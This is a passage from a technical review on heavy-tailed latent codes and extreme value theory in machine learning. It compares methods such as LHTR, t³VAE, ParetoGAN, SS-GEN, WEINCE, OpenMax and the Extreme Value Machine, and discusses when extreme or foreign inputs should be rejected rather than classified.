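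The distance covariance of Wan and Davis could replace the correlation as a test of whether the angle is independent of the norm. With 150 coordinates and a few hundred extreme codes, it might still miss many kinds of dependence. Testing a few relevant features of the angle, such as which coordinate is largest or the extreme classifier's score at a fixed norm, could be more sensitive.

These checks should use new reviews, because the discriminator pushes only the training codes towards the target. They should also treat positive and negative reviews separately and track the share of each above every threshold. This would test the theorem's assumptions directly, with little extra work.

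### Would approximate regularity be enough?

Jalalzai and colleagues respond to the gap in their assumptions by arguing that, in practice, making the overall code regularly varying was enough to improve classification and to generate reviews with the right label. This is a reasonable defence of the method, although their tests don't establish that the code is regularly varying.

A classifier works well above a threshold $t$ if the label probability stays close to some function of the angle for every code longer than $t$. The tail doesn't have to be infinite, so the norms can stop at 9,000. The review generator needs even less, because it multiplies codes by at most 1.5.

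LHTR's extreme classifier may use the norm as well as the angle, so it can be accurate even where the best label depends on both. Its lower error rate on extreme reviews therefore isn't evidence that the codes satisfy any of the theorem's assumptions.

The assumptions matter more for the suggestion that a scale-invariant classifier generalises better to inputs outside the range of the training data. The LHTR experiments could hardly test this. If the test reviews come from the same distribution as the roughly 200,000 training reviews, each has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of having a longer code than all of them. Among the roughly 27,600 Amazon test reviews, we would expect 0.14 such cases. One could test the claim by training LHTR without the longest reviews and then measuring its errors on those whose codes fall beyond the training range.

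## What do other ways of shaping latent tails claim to achieve?

Most other methods with heavy-tailed latent distributions are built to generate rare events. None of the works below measured how well a classifier labels extreme inputs, so they are not evidence on whether a heavy tail reduces tail risk. They show what a network needs to produce a heavy tail, and how easy it is to credit the tail with an improvement that has another cause. Other objectives limit or remove the tail by pushing codes towards a Gaussian or giving every code the same length.

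### Student's t distributions in autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) maps each input to a distribution over codes, described by a mean and a spread. Its loss adds a reconstruction error to a penalty that pulls these distributions towards a prior, usually a standard Gaussian, from which the VAE later draws codes to generate new data. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023) argue in *$t^3$-Variational Autoencoder* that the Gaussian's tail falls too quickly to leave room for unusual inputs, and that the penalty therefore erases some of the structure in the data.

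t³VAE uses Student's t distributions for the prior, the encoder and the decoder. A t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom has tail index $\nu$. One can sample from the prior by drawing a Gaussian vector and dividing all its coordinates by the same random number, which is occasionally close to zero. That number also scales the decoder's noise, so codes far from the origin produce more variable outputs. With 64 coordinates and $\nu = 10$, a code with Euclidean norm 25 gets about 8.6 times the noise variance of a code with norm 8.

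The usual penalty, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, would need numerical integration for some t distributions. Kim and colleagues replace it with the $\gamma$-power divergence, which has a closed form after a small approximation. Training takes about as long as for a Gaussian VAE.

The first test of t³VAE used single numbers drawn from a mixture of two t distributions with five degrees of freedom. Each model trained on 200,000 numbers and then generated 500,000. The Gaussian VAE generated none beyond ±10, where about 140 of 500,000 true draws would lie. With $\nu = 18$, a statistical test found no significant difference between t³VAE's numbers beyond ±6 and real ones (p-values of 0.38 and 0.69 for the two tails).

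The agreement can't extend much further. The true tail index is 5, but every random ingredient of the fitted model has a tail index of at least 18, and its network can't make tails heavier. Doubling a very high threshold leaves 3% of the true exceedances but at most about 0.0004% of the model's. Lower values of $\nu$ made the tail too heavy within the range of the data, so the chosen $\nu$ fits the tail in that range and isn't an estimate of the tail index.

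In two dimensions, only t³VAE passed the test in both tails, and it did so for only one of the five values of $\nu$ that Kim and colleagues report.

### Does the heavy tail explain the better images?

Kim and colleagues also reconstructed photographs of celebrities' faces. They measured the quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of two sets of images; a lower FID means a closer match. A β-VAE is a Gaussian VAE that multiplies the penalty by a constant β.

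| | All faces | Bald | Grey hair | No beard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian VAE | 57.9 | 85.8 | 91.0 | 58.4 |
| β-VAE, β = 0.05 | 40.4 | 69.3 | 71.1 | 40.9 |
| t³VAE, ν = 10 | 39.4 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 40.1 |

Kim and colleagues suggest that heavy tails make t³VAE especially good at rare features. Fewer than 5% of the faces are bald and fewer than 5% have grey hair, while more than half have no beard. But t³VAE improves on the Gaussian VAE by about as much for faces without beards (18.3 points) as for bald ones (19.3). Its advantage over the β-VAE is small for every feature, though larger for the rare ones.

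The loss formula may explain why the two models are so close. A 64 × 64 image in three colours consists of 12,288 numbers, so the encoder's noise has $\nu + 12{,}288$ degrees of freedom. The distribution from which Kim and colleagues draw codes for new faces has the same number, and with so many degrees of freedom both are practically Gaussian.

The penalty on the distance of a cloud's mean from the origin is also the same as in a Gaussian VAE, half the squared norm, but the loss pushes the clouds much less strongly to spread out. A β-VAE has the same effect once we rescale its codes, and the rescaling loses nothing because the decoder can undo it. If the decoder's noise variance is 1, t³VAE on these images is nearly equivalent to a β-VAE with β of about 0.057, for every value of $\nu$ tested. This fits the reported results, where changing $\nu$ from 10 to 2.1 moved the overall FID only from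 39.4 to 40.4.

A weaker penalty may not fully explain t³VAE's advantage. For the smaller CIFAR-100 images, the formula gives almost the same β, but the tuned β-VAE (β = 0.1) did clearly worse than t³VAE, with 114.1 against 97.5 when classes were balanced. The gap grew to 160.6 against 128.7 when the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest.

Even if the tail did help with rare classes, it might not help with extreme codes. Bald faces are rare in the dataset, but Kim and colleagues don't report whether the codes for these faces have large norms. They also didn't train a classifier on latent codes.

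### Heavy-tailed noise reaches few directions

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random noise into samples, against a discriminator like the one in LHTR. An ordinary ReLU generator fed Gaussian noise has light-tailed outputs, by the Lipschitz argument in the previous section. ParetoGAN (Huster et al., 2021) therefore feeds the generator Pareto-distributed noise. Engelke and colleagues report that heavy-tailed noise improves the tails of single coordinates, but the joint tail only to some extent.

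*A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes* proves that if a ReLU network's noise coordinates are independent and heavy-tailed, its most extreme outputs point in at most as many directions as there are noise coordinates. This is why the joint tail is difficult. A very long noise vector almost always has one huge coordinate, and along each noise axis the network eventually becomes linear, so its output grows in a fixed direction.

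Suppose a generator has two noise coordinates, and its output grows along (3, 1) when the first is very large and along (1, 2) when the second is very large. Its most extreme samples then lie close to one of those two lines, and almost none lie along (1, 1), even if a third of the extremes in the real data do.

The paper avoids this by generating the norm and the angle with separate VAEs. The first produces a heavy-tailed norm, roughly by multiplying a heavy-tailed latent number by a factor with a lighter tail. Such a product keeps the tail index of the heavier factor. For example, if $Z$ exceeds a large $t$ with probability $1/t$, and $A$ is independently 1 or 3 with equal probability, then $AZ$ exceeds $t$ with probability

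$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac1t + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac3t = \frac2t.$$

The scale has changed, but the tail index is still 1. The tail index can be fixed in advance or learned during training. On simulated data with a true index of 1.5, the learned values averaged 1.56, with a standard deviation of 0.2. (The proof that the norm has the intended tail index assumes that one of the network's outputs is constant, which the implementation relaxes.)

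The second VAE generates the angle and takes $1/(1+r)$ as an input, where $r$ is the norm. This input is 0.01 at a norm of 99 and 0.001 at 999, so the distribution of angles barely changes between the two. Norm and angle thus become independent at large norms, as regular variation requires. Setting this input to zero gives samples from the angular measure.

The main experiment with real data trained models on 730 days of river flow at five stations on the Danube and compared the models' samples with 17,486 other days. The table shows how often several stations exceeded their own 99% levels on the same day, which never happened in the training data.

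| | Three stations | Four stations | Five stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test days | 0.48% | 0.40% | 0.25% |
| Separate norm and angle | 0.22% | 0.20% | 0.18% |
| ParetoGAN | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.09% |
| Standard VAE | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

The separate model comes closest, but it produces fewer than half as many three-station floods as the test data contain. ParetoGAN's figures for three and four stations are identical, and remained so in repeated runs. The authors attribute this to the small number of directions it can reach. They tuned ParetoGAN themselves and acknowledge that their settings may not be the best. The reference values are also uncertain, because 0.25% of the test days is only about 44 days, and high water usually lasts several days in a row.

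### A standard generator for the angles

A stress law is the distribution of a system's state given that something has gone badly wrong, such as the losses on other investments when one portfolio has a terrible day. Gupta and Deo (2026), in *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws*, present a method called SS-GEN that learns such laws with an ordinary generator. They contrast it with methods that change the latent distribution, among which they also list diffusion models (which generate data by gradually removing noise) with heavy-tailed noise. SS-GEN has four steps:

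1. Keep the data vectors whose norm exceeds a threshold $t$.
2. Divide each by its norm, and train a standard GAN on the resulting angles.
3. Estimate the tail index from the norms with the Hill estimator.
4. Generate a new vector by multiplying an angle from the GAN by a norm drawn from a Pareto distribution above $t$.

The GAN only has to learn a distribution on a bounded set, so it doesn't need heavy-tailed noise. Under the theorem's assumptions, the relative error of the modelled density tends to zero as the threshold $t$ rises, uniformly over all norms and angles. But the theorem takes the true distribution of angles above $t$ as given, so it doesn't cover the GAN's error or the error in the tail index.

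It also requires the limiting density to be finite in every direction. That excludes LHTR's target, whose limiting density grows without bound towards the axes.

Gupta and Deo tested SS-GEN on simulated vectors with ten coordinates, using the 100 longest of 1,000. They treated a weighted sum of the coordinates as a portfolio's loss, then estimated the level that this loss exceeds with a given probability and the average loss beyond that level.

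| Probability of a larger loss | Level: true | Level: estimated | Average beyond it: true | Average beyond it: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.48 | 2.55 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| 1% | 5.11 | 5.08 | 8.13 | 8.59 |
| 0.1% | 11.92 | 13.03 | 18.66 | 21.85 |

The estimates are medians over 1,000 repetitions. At the 0.1% level, 95% of the estimates of the average lay between 12.8 and 37.3. That range does not include variation between training runs, because this experiment used a GAN trained only once.

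Errors in the tail index are probably a large part of the problem. With 100 exceedances, the Hill estimator is typically off by about 10%. If the index is 2.5 and we estimate 2.25, extrapolating from the top 10% to the top 0.1% multiplies the norm by 7.7 instead of 6.3, so the extrapolated norm is 23% too large.

In a second experiment, Gupta and Deo took the worst 1% of outcomes for one portfolio and examined the losses of another that partly overlapped with it. The largest gap from the true cumulative distribution of those losses was 0.058 for SS-GEN, 0.151 for a fitted multivariate t distribution and 0.270 for a fresh sample of 1,000 from the true distribution. They didn't compare SS-GEN with other generative models made for extremes, such as ParetoGAN.

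Learning the angles becomes harder with more coordinates. In a preliminary test with 20 coordinates, the error in the 5% level was 1.2% when the GAN learned from the longest fifth of the vectors, but 11.8% when it learned from the longest tenth. LHTR's codes have 150 coordinates, so this kind of generator would probably need many more extreme examples.

SS-GEN also has a version for light tails, including Gaussian ones, where the distribution of the norm depends on direction. For two standard Gaussian coordinates with correlation 0.5, for example, the density at norm $r$ falls as $e^{-r^2/3}$ along the diagonal (1, 1) but as $e^{-r^2}$ along (1, −1). The longest vectors cluster around the diagonal, so norm and angle don't become independent.

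The guarantee for this version is weaker, because it concerns the ratio of the logarithms of the estimated and true probabilities. If the true probability is $10^{-20}$, an estimate of $10^{-19}$ is ten times too large, but its logarithm is within 5% of the correct value. Gupta and Deo report no experiments with light tails.

Their data are unlabeled vectors that don't come from an encoder. One could apply SS-GEN to the long codes of each class separately and give the generated codes that class's label. This would create codes in new directions, whereas GENELIEX only lengthens existing codes. One would still need a decoder to turn the codes into text, and would have to test whether the new examples reduce errors on extreme inputs.

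### Similarity scores cannot have heavy tails

Contrastive learning trains an encoder without labels. It makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping, and rewards the encoder for giving them similar codes. The standard loss, InfoNCE, compares one copy (the anchor) with its partner and with $K$ copies of other images, called negatives. If $s_0$ is the similarity to the partner and $s_1, \dots, s_K$ are the similarities to the negatives, the loss for this anchor is

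$$-\ln \frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{\sum_{i=0}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between scores. The similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between two codes, so it can't exceed 1. A heavy-tailed variable must exceed every threshold with positive probability, which rules out a heavy tail for cosines.

*When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren and colleagues, 2026) examines what tail the highest scores have instead. The InfoNCE formula is exactly the probability that the partner ranks first if we add independent Gumbel noise to every score. Gumbel noise has an exponential tail and no upper limit, while the scores are bounded above.

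When there are many candidates and the tail has an endpoint at 1, the theory suggests making the chance that a candidate with similarity $s$ wins proportional to $(1-s)^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ describes the tail near the endpoint. This rule differs most from InfoNCE for near-duplicates. With temperature $\tau = 0.5$, InfoNCE makes a candidate with similarity 0.98 only 1.17 times as likely to win as one with similarity 0.90. With $\beta = 1$, the endpoint rule makes it five times as likely, because its distance from 1 is 0.02 instead of 0.10.

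A bounded score doesn't always have this kind of tail, because the probability can fall so fast near the endpoint that the tail looks exponential. In one trained encoder, the generalised Pareto fit to the highest similarities had a shape parameter of −0.39. Codes spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions would give $-2/(d-1)$, which is about −0.4 for six dimensions and nearly zero for 150.

The proposed loss, WEINCE, blends the two rules separately for each anchor. It relies more on the endpoint rule when a negative is very close to the anchor and the highest scores fit a tail with an endpoint. The blending adds no trainable weights, and it lengthened training steps by less than 1% in one timed run.

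Erol and colleagues compared encoders by freezing each one and training a linear classifier on its features. Replacing the InfoNCE loss with WEINCE raised accuracy from 51.2% to 56.0% for a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-100. For a smaller network on Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy was 30.8% with InfoNCE and 30.7% with WEINCE. WEINCE also raised the rank correlation between a BERT encoder's sentence similarity ratings and the reference scores from 0.717 to 0.764.

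These accuracies are measured on whole test sets, and the "extremes" in the analysis are pairs of unusually similar codes. A large norm doesn't make a code extreme in this sense, because cosine similarity ignores the norm. Erol and colleagues show that matching a loss to the correct type of tail can improve an encoder, but the correct type here is bounded.

### What Gaussian and spherical codes do to extreme inputs

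According to Kim and colleagues, the main reasons for using Gaussians in a VAE are that they are easy to sample during training and give the penalty a simple formula. The penalty is meant to make the encoder keep only useful information.

If 150-coordinate codes followed a standard Gaussian exactly, their Euclidean norms would hardly vary. The median would be 12.2, a quarter would exceed 12.7, and only one in a million would exceed 15.7, which is 29% above the median. A small error in the encoder could therefore move an input across the threshold.

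A classifier trained on such codes would rarely receive one much longer than those it had seen, which limits the overconfidence that ReLU networks show far from the training data. But unusual inputs end up closer to ordinary ones without becoming easier to label, so the classifier may treat them as ordinary. The codes are also Gaussian at best for inputs like the training data, and the objective doesn't control where the encoder puts other inputs.

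Spherical codes all have length 1, as in many contrastive systems. Some VAEs also use a prior on the sphere, which Kim and colleagues list among the proposed remedies for the Gaussian prior's excessive pull. Gaussian and spherical codes differ less in high dimensions, because the norms of Gaussian codes with 150 coordinates vary by only about 6%.

Projecting codes onto a sphere maps (9, 1) and (9,000, 1,000) to the same point, so a classifier must give them the same label with the same confidence. The theory of the best classifier supports this for long codes, if its assumptions hold. But normalisation also removes the norm from codes in the bulk, where the theory gives no reason to ignore it.

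Normalisation can magnify noise in short codes. For example, the codes (0.02, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.02) are almost identical before normalisation, and the difference between them may be noise, but afterwards they lie about 37 degrees apart on the unit circle.

Normalisation also discards each code's norm, which might have helped flag unusual inputs. We could save the norm before dividing by it, but the contrastive loss doesn't depend on it, so training doesn't directly push the encoder to produce longer codes for unusual inputs. We would have to measure whether it does so anyway.

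### The methods compared

LHTR is the only method in the table with a reported error rate on extreme inputs.

| Method | Target tail | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHTR | Codes with tail index 1 | Fewer mistakes on extreme inputs | 41% fewer than the baseline on extreme Amazon reviews and 19% fewer on Yelp, without a Gaussian control |
| t³VAE | Student's t prior with tail index ν | Better samples from the tail and better images of rare classes | Kim and colleagues report an FID of 39.4 on faces, against 57.9 for a Gaussian VAE and 40.4 for a β-VAE |
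| ParetoGAN | Pareto noise | Heavy-tailed samples | 0.09% five-station floods against a true 0.25%, in a comparison by the authors of a rival method |
| Separate VAEs for norm and angle | Norm with a fixed or learned tail index | Realistic joint extremes beyond the data | *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes* reports 0.18% five-station floods against a true 0.25% |
| SS-GEN | Pareto norm, with angles from a standard GAN | Accurate probabilities of rare events | Gupta and Deo report errors of 3% at the 5% loss level and 9% at the 0.1% level, on simulated data |
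| WEINCE | Similarity scores with an endpoint at 1 | Better general-purpose features | Erol and colleagues report gains of up to 4.8 points in accuracy on whole test sets |
| Gaussian VAE | Light-tailed codes | Simple training and compact codes | No samples beyond ±10 in the test on single numbers, where about 140 would be expected |
| Normalised codes | No tail in the Euclidean norm | Comparison by direction alone | No test on inputs that would otherwise have long codes |

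## When is it better to reject an extreme input than to classify it?

It is better to reject an input and send it to a person when the risk of a wrong label outweighs the extra work. A large norm alone doesn't justify rejection. LHTR labelled 92% of the extreme Amazon reviews correctly, so rejecting them all would give up 23 correct labels for every two mistakes avoided. That is worthwhile only if referring a review to a person is less than 8% as bad as mislabelling it.

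The case for rejection is stronger when an input belongs to a class absent from training, because every available label is wrong. Open-set recognition is the task of spotting such inputs while labelling the others. OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine use extreme value theory for this.

### OpenMax step by step

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, proposed OpenMax as a replacement for the softmax function. OpenMax uses the class scores that a network computes just before the softmax. These scores form the input's activation vector, which has one coordinate per class and so is usually not the latent code. Each class has a typical pattern of scores. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also gets high scores for other sharks, but not for baseballs.

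After ordinary training, OpenMax needs three more steps:

1. For each class, average the activation vectors of the training images that the network labels correctly.
2. Measure how far each of these vectors is from the average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (20 per class in the experiments).

It then processes a new image as follows:

1. Take the $\alpha$ classes with the highest scores and measure the image's distance $d$ from each class average. The fitted distribution gives the probability $F(d) = 1 - e^{-(d/\lambda)^\kappa}$ that the image is an outlier for that class (leaving out a shift of the distances).
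2. Multiply the $i$-th highest score by $1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}F(d)$.
3. Add up the amounts removed from the scores, and make the total the score of an extra "unknown" class.
4. Apply the softmax to all the scores. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the highest probability is below a chosen threshold.

The printed algorithm uses $e^{-(d/\lambda)^\kappa}$ instead of $F(d)$, which would penalise images close to the average. This is presumably a mistake, since the paper's text describes the cumulative Weibull probability, as does *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017).

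For example, suppose the classes are horse, ship and plane, with an average activation vector of (9, 1, 0) for horses and (1, 9, 0) for ships. Let $\alpha = 3$, $\kappa = 4$ and $\lambda = 3$. An image with scores (6, 5, 0) is at distance 5 from the horse average and 6.4 from the ship average, so both outlier probabilities are nearly 1. The horse score falls by two thirds, from 6 to 2, and the ship score by one third, from 5 to 3.3. The plane score, which ranks third, stays at 0. The 5.7 points removed become the score for "unknown", which then has the highest probability, 89%.

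| Scores (horse, ship, plane) | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 0) | horse, 99.9% | horse, 99.8% |
| (6, 5, 0) | horse, 73% | unknown, 89% |
| (90, 10, 0) | horse, nearly 100% | unknown, nearly 100% |

The last vector is ten times the horse average, so it has the same direction. An angular classifier would label it a horse, while OpenMax rejects it because it is far from every training example. Bendale and Boult intended OpenMax to reject such points. They used a mixture of Euclidean and cosine distance, pointing out that cosine distance alone would accept points that are far away but at a small angle. In their experiments, though, cosine distance alone did only marginally worse.

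"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" tested OpenMax on 80,000 images using AlexNet, an image network trained on 1,000 classes. Of the images, 50,000 came from the known classes, 15,000 came from 360 other classes, and 15,000 were "fooling" images, artificial patterns that people can't recognise but that networks label with high confidence. OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the plain network. Rejecting images with low softmax confidence, at the best threshold, gave a gain of 6,397. OpenMax's distances and Weibull fit together account for the rest, about a third of the total gain, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

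OpenMax often fails to reject images from unknown classes that closely resemble a known one, such as another species of shark. Fitting the Weibull distribution to more than 20 distances made it reject more unknown images, but also more images from known classes.

### The Extreme Value Machine

For each training point, *The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015) fits a Weibull distribution to half the distances between that point and the nearest training points of other classes. The fit gives the probability that a new input at distance $d$ belongs with that point, $e^{-(d/\lambda)^\kappa}$. Each class gets the highest probability among its points, and the input is labeled "unknown" if no class reaches a threshold. To save memory, the method discards points that others of the same class cover.

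Rudd and colleagues applied this to codes of 4,096 numbers from AlexNet. They used cosine similarity because Euclidean distance worked poorly, so the norm of a code had no effect. Based on their tuning procedure, they fitted each distribution to 33,998 distances, about half the training set. They argue that a space with so many dimensions has many boundary points, but fitting to half of the data is hard to reconcile with a theory about extremes.

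Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, raise further objections to the method. It assumes that the distance between classes can be arbitrarily small, which is false if the classes are perfectly separated. It also fits the limit distribution for maxima to a set of the most extreme values, for which the generalised Pareto distribution is the right choice. The most serious problem in practice is that the method assigns too much space to a class far from all the others. Suppose all points of class A lie within 1 of the origin and class B is 100 away. The half-distances are then about 50, so the method would label an input 30 from the origin as A, although it is far from all the training data.

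Their alternative, the GPD classifier, uses a new input's distances to its nearest training points and ignores the distances between known classes. It divides each of these distances by the next one beyond them and averages the logarithms of the ratios. If the input lies where training data occur, this average should be about $-1/p$ in $p$ dimensions. If it lies outside, all the distances are similar and the average is close to zero. With $p = 2$, nearest distances of 1, 2 and 3 followed by 4 give −0.79, which is compatible with −0.5 for so few points. Distances of 51, 52 and 53 followed by 54 give −0.04, which suggests an unknown input. But a familiar input would also give about −0.04 in 26 dimensions, so the two cases are harder to tell apart in codes with many dimensions.

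All three methods fit a tail to distances within an existing representation, and they don't need the vectors themselves to be regularly varying. LHTR instead trains an encoder to change the tail of the codes. Success for LHTR means mislabeling few extreme inputs from known classes, while success for open-set methods means detecting unknown inputs without rejecting too many familiar ones. A good result on one measure doesn't imply a good result on the other.

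### Foreign inputs often have short codes

A rule that rejects codes with large norms would miss many inputs from outside the training distribution. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) found that these inputs concentrate around a single point in feature space, and used closeness to that point to detect them. Images from outside the distribution often have smaller feature norms, which *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) attributes to training, since training forces the network to produce large features for the images it learns from. These images tend to activate the network less, though fooling images and adversarial attacks can still activate it strongly.

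Some methods use this pattern directly. According to *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021), the Objectosphere loss trains a network to give unknown examples features with small norms. *Out-of-distribution detection based on subspace projection of high-dimensional features* (2024) uses the norm as a familiarity score, but warns that a single such measure is unsuitable when there are very many classes.

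Müller and Hein (2025) show that a small norm isn't a reliable sign either, and they attribute the earlier findings mostly to simple networks trained for a very long time. They also show that the norm can mislead a detector that isn't designed to use it, such as one based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector is from the nearest class average relative to the spread of the training data. When this detector was used on the image network SwinV2-B, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 58.2% of foreign ones. Images with long features looked foreign to the detector and images with short features looked familiar, whatever their origin. Artificially lengthening the features of foreign images improved detection, and shortening them made it worse.

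The Mahalanobis method assumes Gaussian features, but SwinV2-B's feature norms had much heavier tails than a Gaussian would produce. Dividing each feature vector by its norm made the features closer to Gaussian and consistently improved detection across the networks tested. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) also reports large gains from normalisation when the foreign images were very different from the training images. It notes that, without normalisation, a perfect picture of a cat could look foreign just because its norm is unusually high.

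This evidence comes from image networks with ordinary training. As with Gaussian codes, LHTR's objective doesn't control where foreign reviews end up.

### Would a better classifier be enough?

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) argue that a good ordinary classifier makes dedicated open-set methods largely unnecessary. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random image from a known class gets a higher familiarity score than a random image from an unknown class. On the standard small benchmarks, AUROC had a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy on the known classes. Across different types of network on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

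They then improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied images and softer training labels, and used its highest class score to decide what to reject. This matched or beat the best dedicated methods and set new records on four of six benchmarks. The same training changes also improved the leading dedicated method, but left it with only a negligible advantage. This suggests some earlier comparisons used a weak baseline.

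The softmax removes information about the size of the highest score. Scores of (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give a confidence of 88%, although the highest scores are 2 and 12. The improved baseline uses the highest score itself and rejects an input when that score is low. Because a linear layer's scores grow with the norm of the code, this baseline tends to accept inputs with long codes rather than reject them as extreme. It would reject many foreign inputs with short codes but could accept a foreign input with a long code.

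Calibration concerns only the known classes, and *MetaMax* (2022) cites evidence that standard calibration methods work poorly once unknown classes appear. This weakens the suggestion by Vaze and colleagues that more accurate classifiers are better calibrated and should therefore assign lower confidence to inputs from unknown classes.

Müller and Hein's 2025 results also show that choosing a network for its accuracy doesn't ensure that every rejection rule will work well with it. SwinV2-B labels 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.5% for a vision transformer they also tested. But with the unnormalised Mahalanobis distance, the vision transformer accepted only 31.3% of foreign images, far fewer than SwinV2-B. These results don't contradict Vaze and colleagues, who used class scores and found a much tighter relationship between accuracy and detection within one family of networks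 than across families.

OpenMax is still in use. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) applies it to plankton images, alongside a method that learns similarities between images.

### A threshold for almost no missed cases

*Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, October 2026) uses extreme value theory to decide when a negative label is safe. In cancer screening, a false negative is a missed cancer, while a false positive may only lead to another test, so a positive label works much like a referral.

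Suppose the training data contain 100 cancers, and the highest score among them is 8. If we label only patients with scores above 8 as negative, the chance of missing the next cancer is 1 in 101, since any of the 101 cancers is equally likely to have the highest score. Methods that set the threshold using ranks can't do better. Gruffaz and colleagues want a false negative rate well below one divided by the number of positive examples, so they add a margin beyond the highest positive score.

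To find the margin, the method takes the highest-scoring positive examples, roughly the square root of the total number of positives (here ten), and averages how far their scores exceed the eleventh-highest. If the average is 0.5, the margin for a confidence setting of 0.95 is $-0.5\ln(0.05) = 1.5$, and only scores above 9.5 get a negative label. If the tail is exponential with this average excess, the chance of missing the next cancer falls to about 1 in 2,000. If a test indicates that the scores have an upper limit, the method estimates that limit and uses it as the threshold. It handles unusually low scores in the same way and can apply these thresholds to several features.

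The method assumes that the tail isn't heavy, because a heavy tail could require a margin so large that nobody gets a negative label. For example, if 10% of cancers score above 6.5 and the tail index is 1, the threshold for the same rate of 1 in 2,000 would be $6.5 \times 200 = 1{,}300$. The assumption may be false for a given score. The norm of an LHTR code would be a particularly bad choice of score if training worked as intended, because the norm would then have a heavy tail.

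Gruffaz and colleagues compared methods on four real datasets by the number of correct negatives per missed case. A version that sets thresholds directly on the features did best on average over three datasets, covering credit card fraud, corruption and a cancer screening trial, although their methods slightly underperformed on the fraud data. These tests can't confirm such a low false negative rate. The fraud data contain 492 positive cases, so even if a method missed none of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, three times the limit of 1 in 492. Gruffaz and colleagues treat their theory mainly as motivation for the method, and they warn that the method needs clean labels, because a single healthy patient wrongly recorded as having cancer could move the threshold.

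### Which extreme inputs should get a label?

Classifying an extreme input is reasonable if new inputs come from the training distribution and the relationship between direction and label remains stable as the norm grows. The theory can't establish either condition for a single input, but data can provide some evidence.

One can check for a change in the source by counting how many new inputs exceed the threshold. If a quarter of training reviews were extreme, about 250 of the next 1,000 from the same source should be too, with a standard deviation of about 14. A count of 400 would strongly suggest that the source has changed, but a count of 250 would be weaker evidence that it hasn't, because reviews from a different source can have any norm.

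The direction of a code can also help decide whether to reject it. Engelke and colleagues review methods that separate normal extremes from abnormal ones by multiplying a radial score, which falls as the norm grows, by a directional score, which is low in unusual directions. For example, suppose the radial score is one divided by the norm, and the directional score is the share of extreme training codes in a similar direction. A code with norm 1,000 in a direction shared by 30% of the extremes scores 0.0003. A code with norm 100 in a direction shared by 0.2% of them scores 0.00002. The second code is the better candidate for rejection, despite its smaller norm, because the classifier was trained on few extremes in that direction. These methods apply only to extremes, so unusual inputs in the bulk need another detector.

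Even in a well-covered direction, rejection can be better if the classes overlap there. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the probability of a positive label equals the first coordinate's share of the sum, and the best classifier mislabels 25% of extreme codes. If it rejects codes with a share between 0.4 and 0.6, it rejects a fifth of them and mislabels 20% of the rest. This rule depends only on direction, so it works equally well at any large norm.

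Rejection is also safer if the best label for a direction changes with the norm, if inputs come from a new source, or if they may belong to unknown classes. In those cases, the error rate measured on extreme test inputs no longer applies, and someone would have to label a sample of the new extremes to estimate it again.
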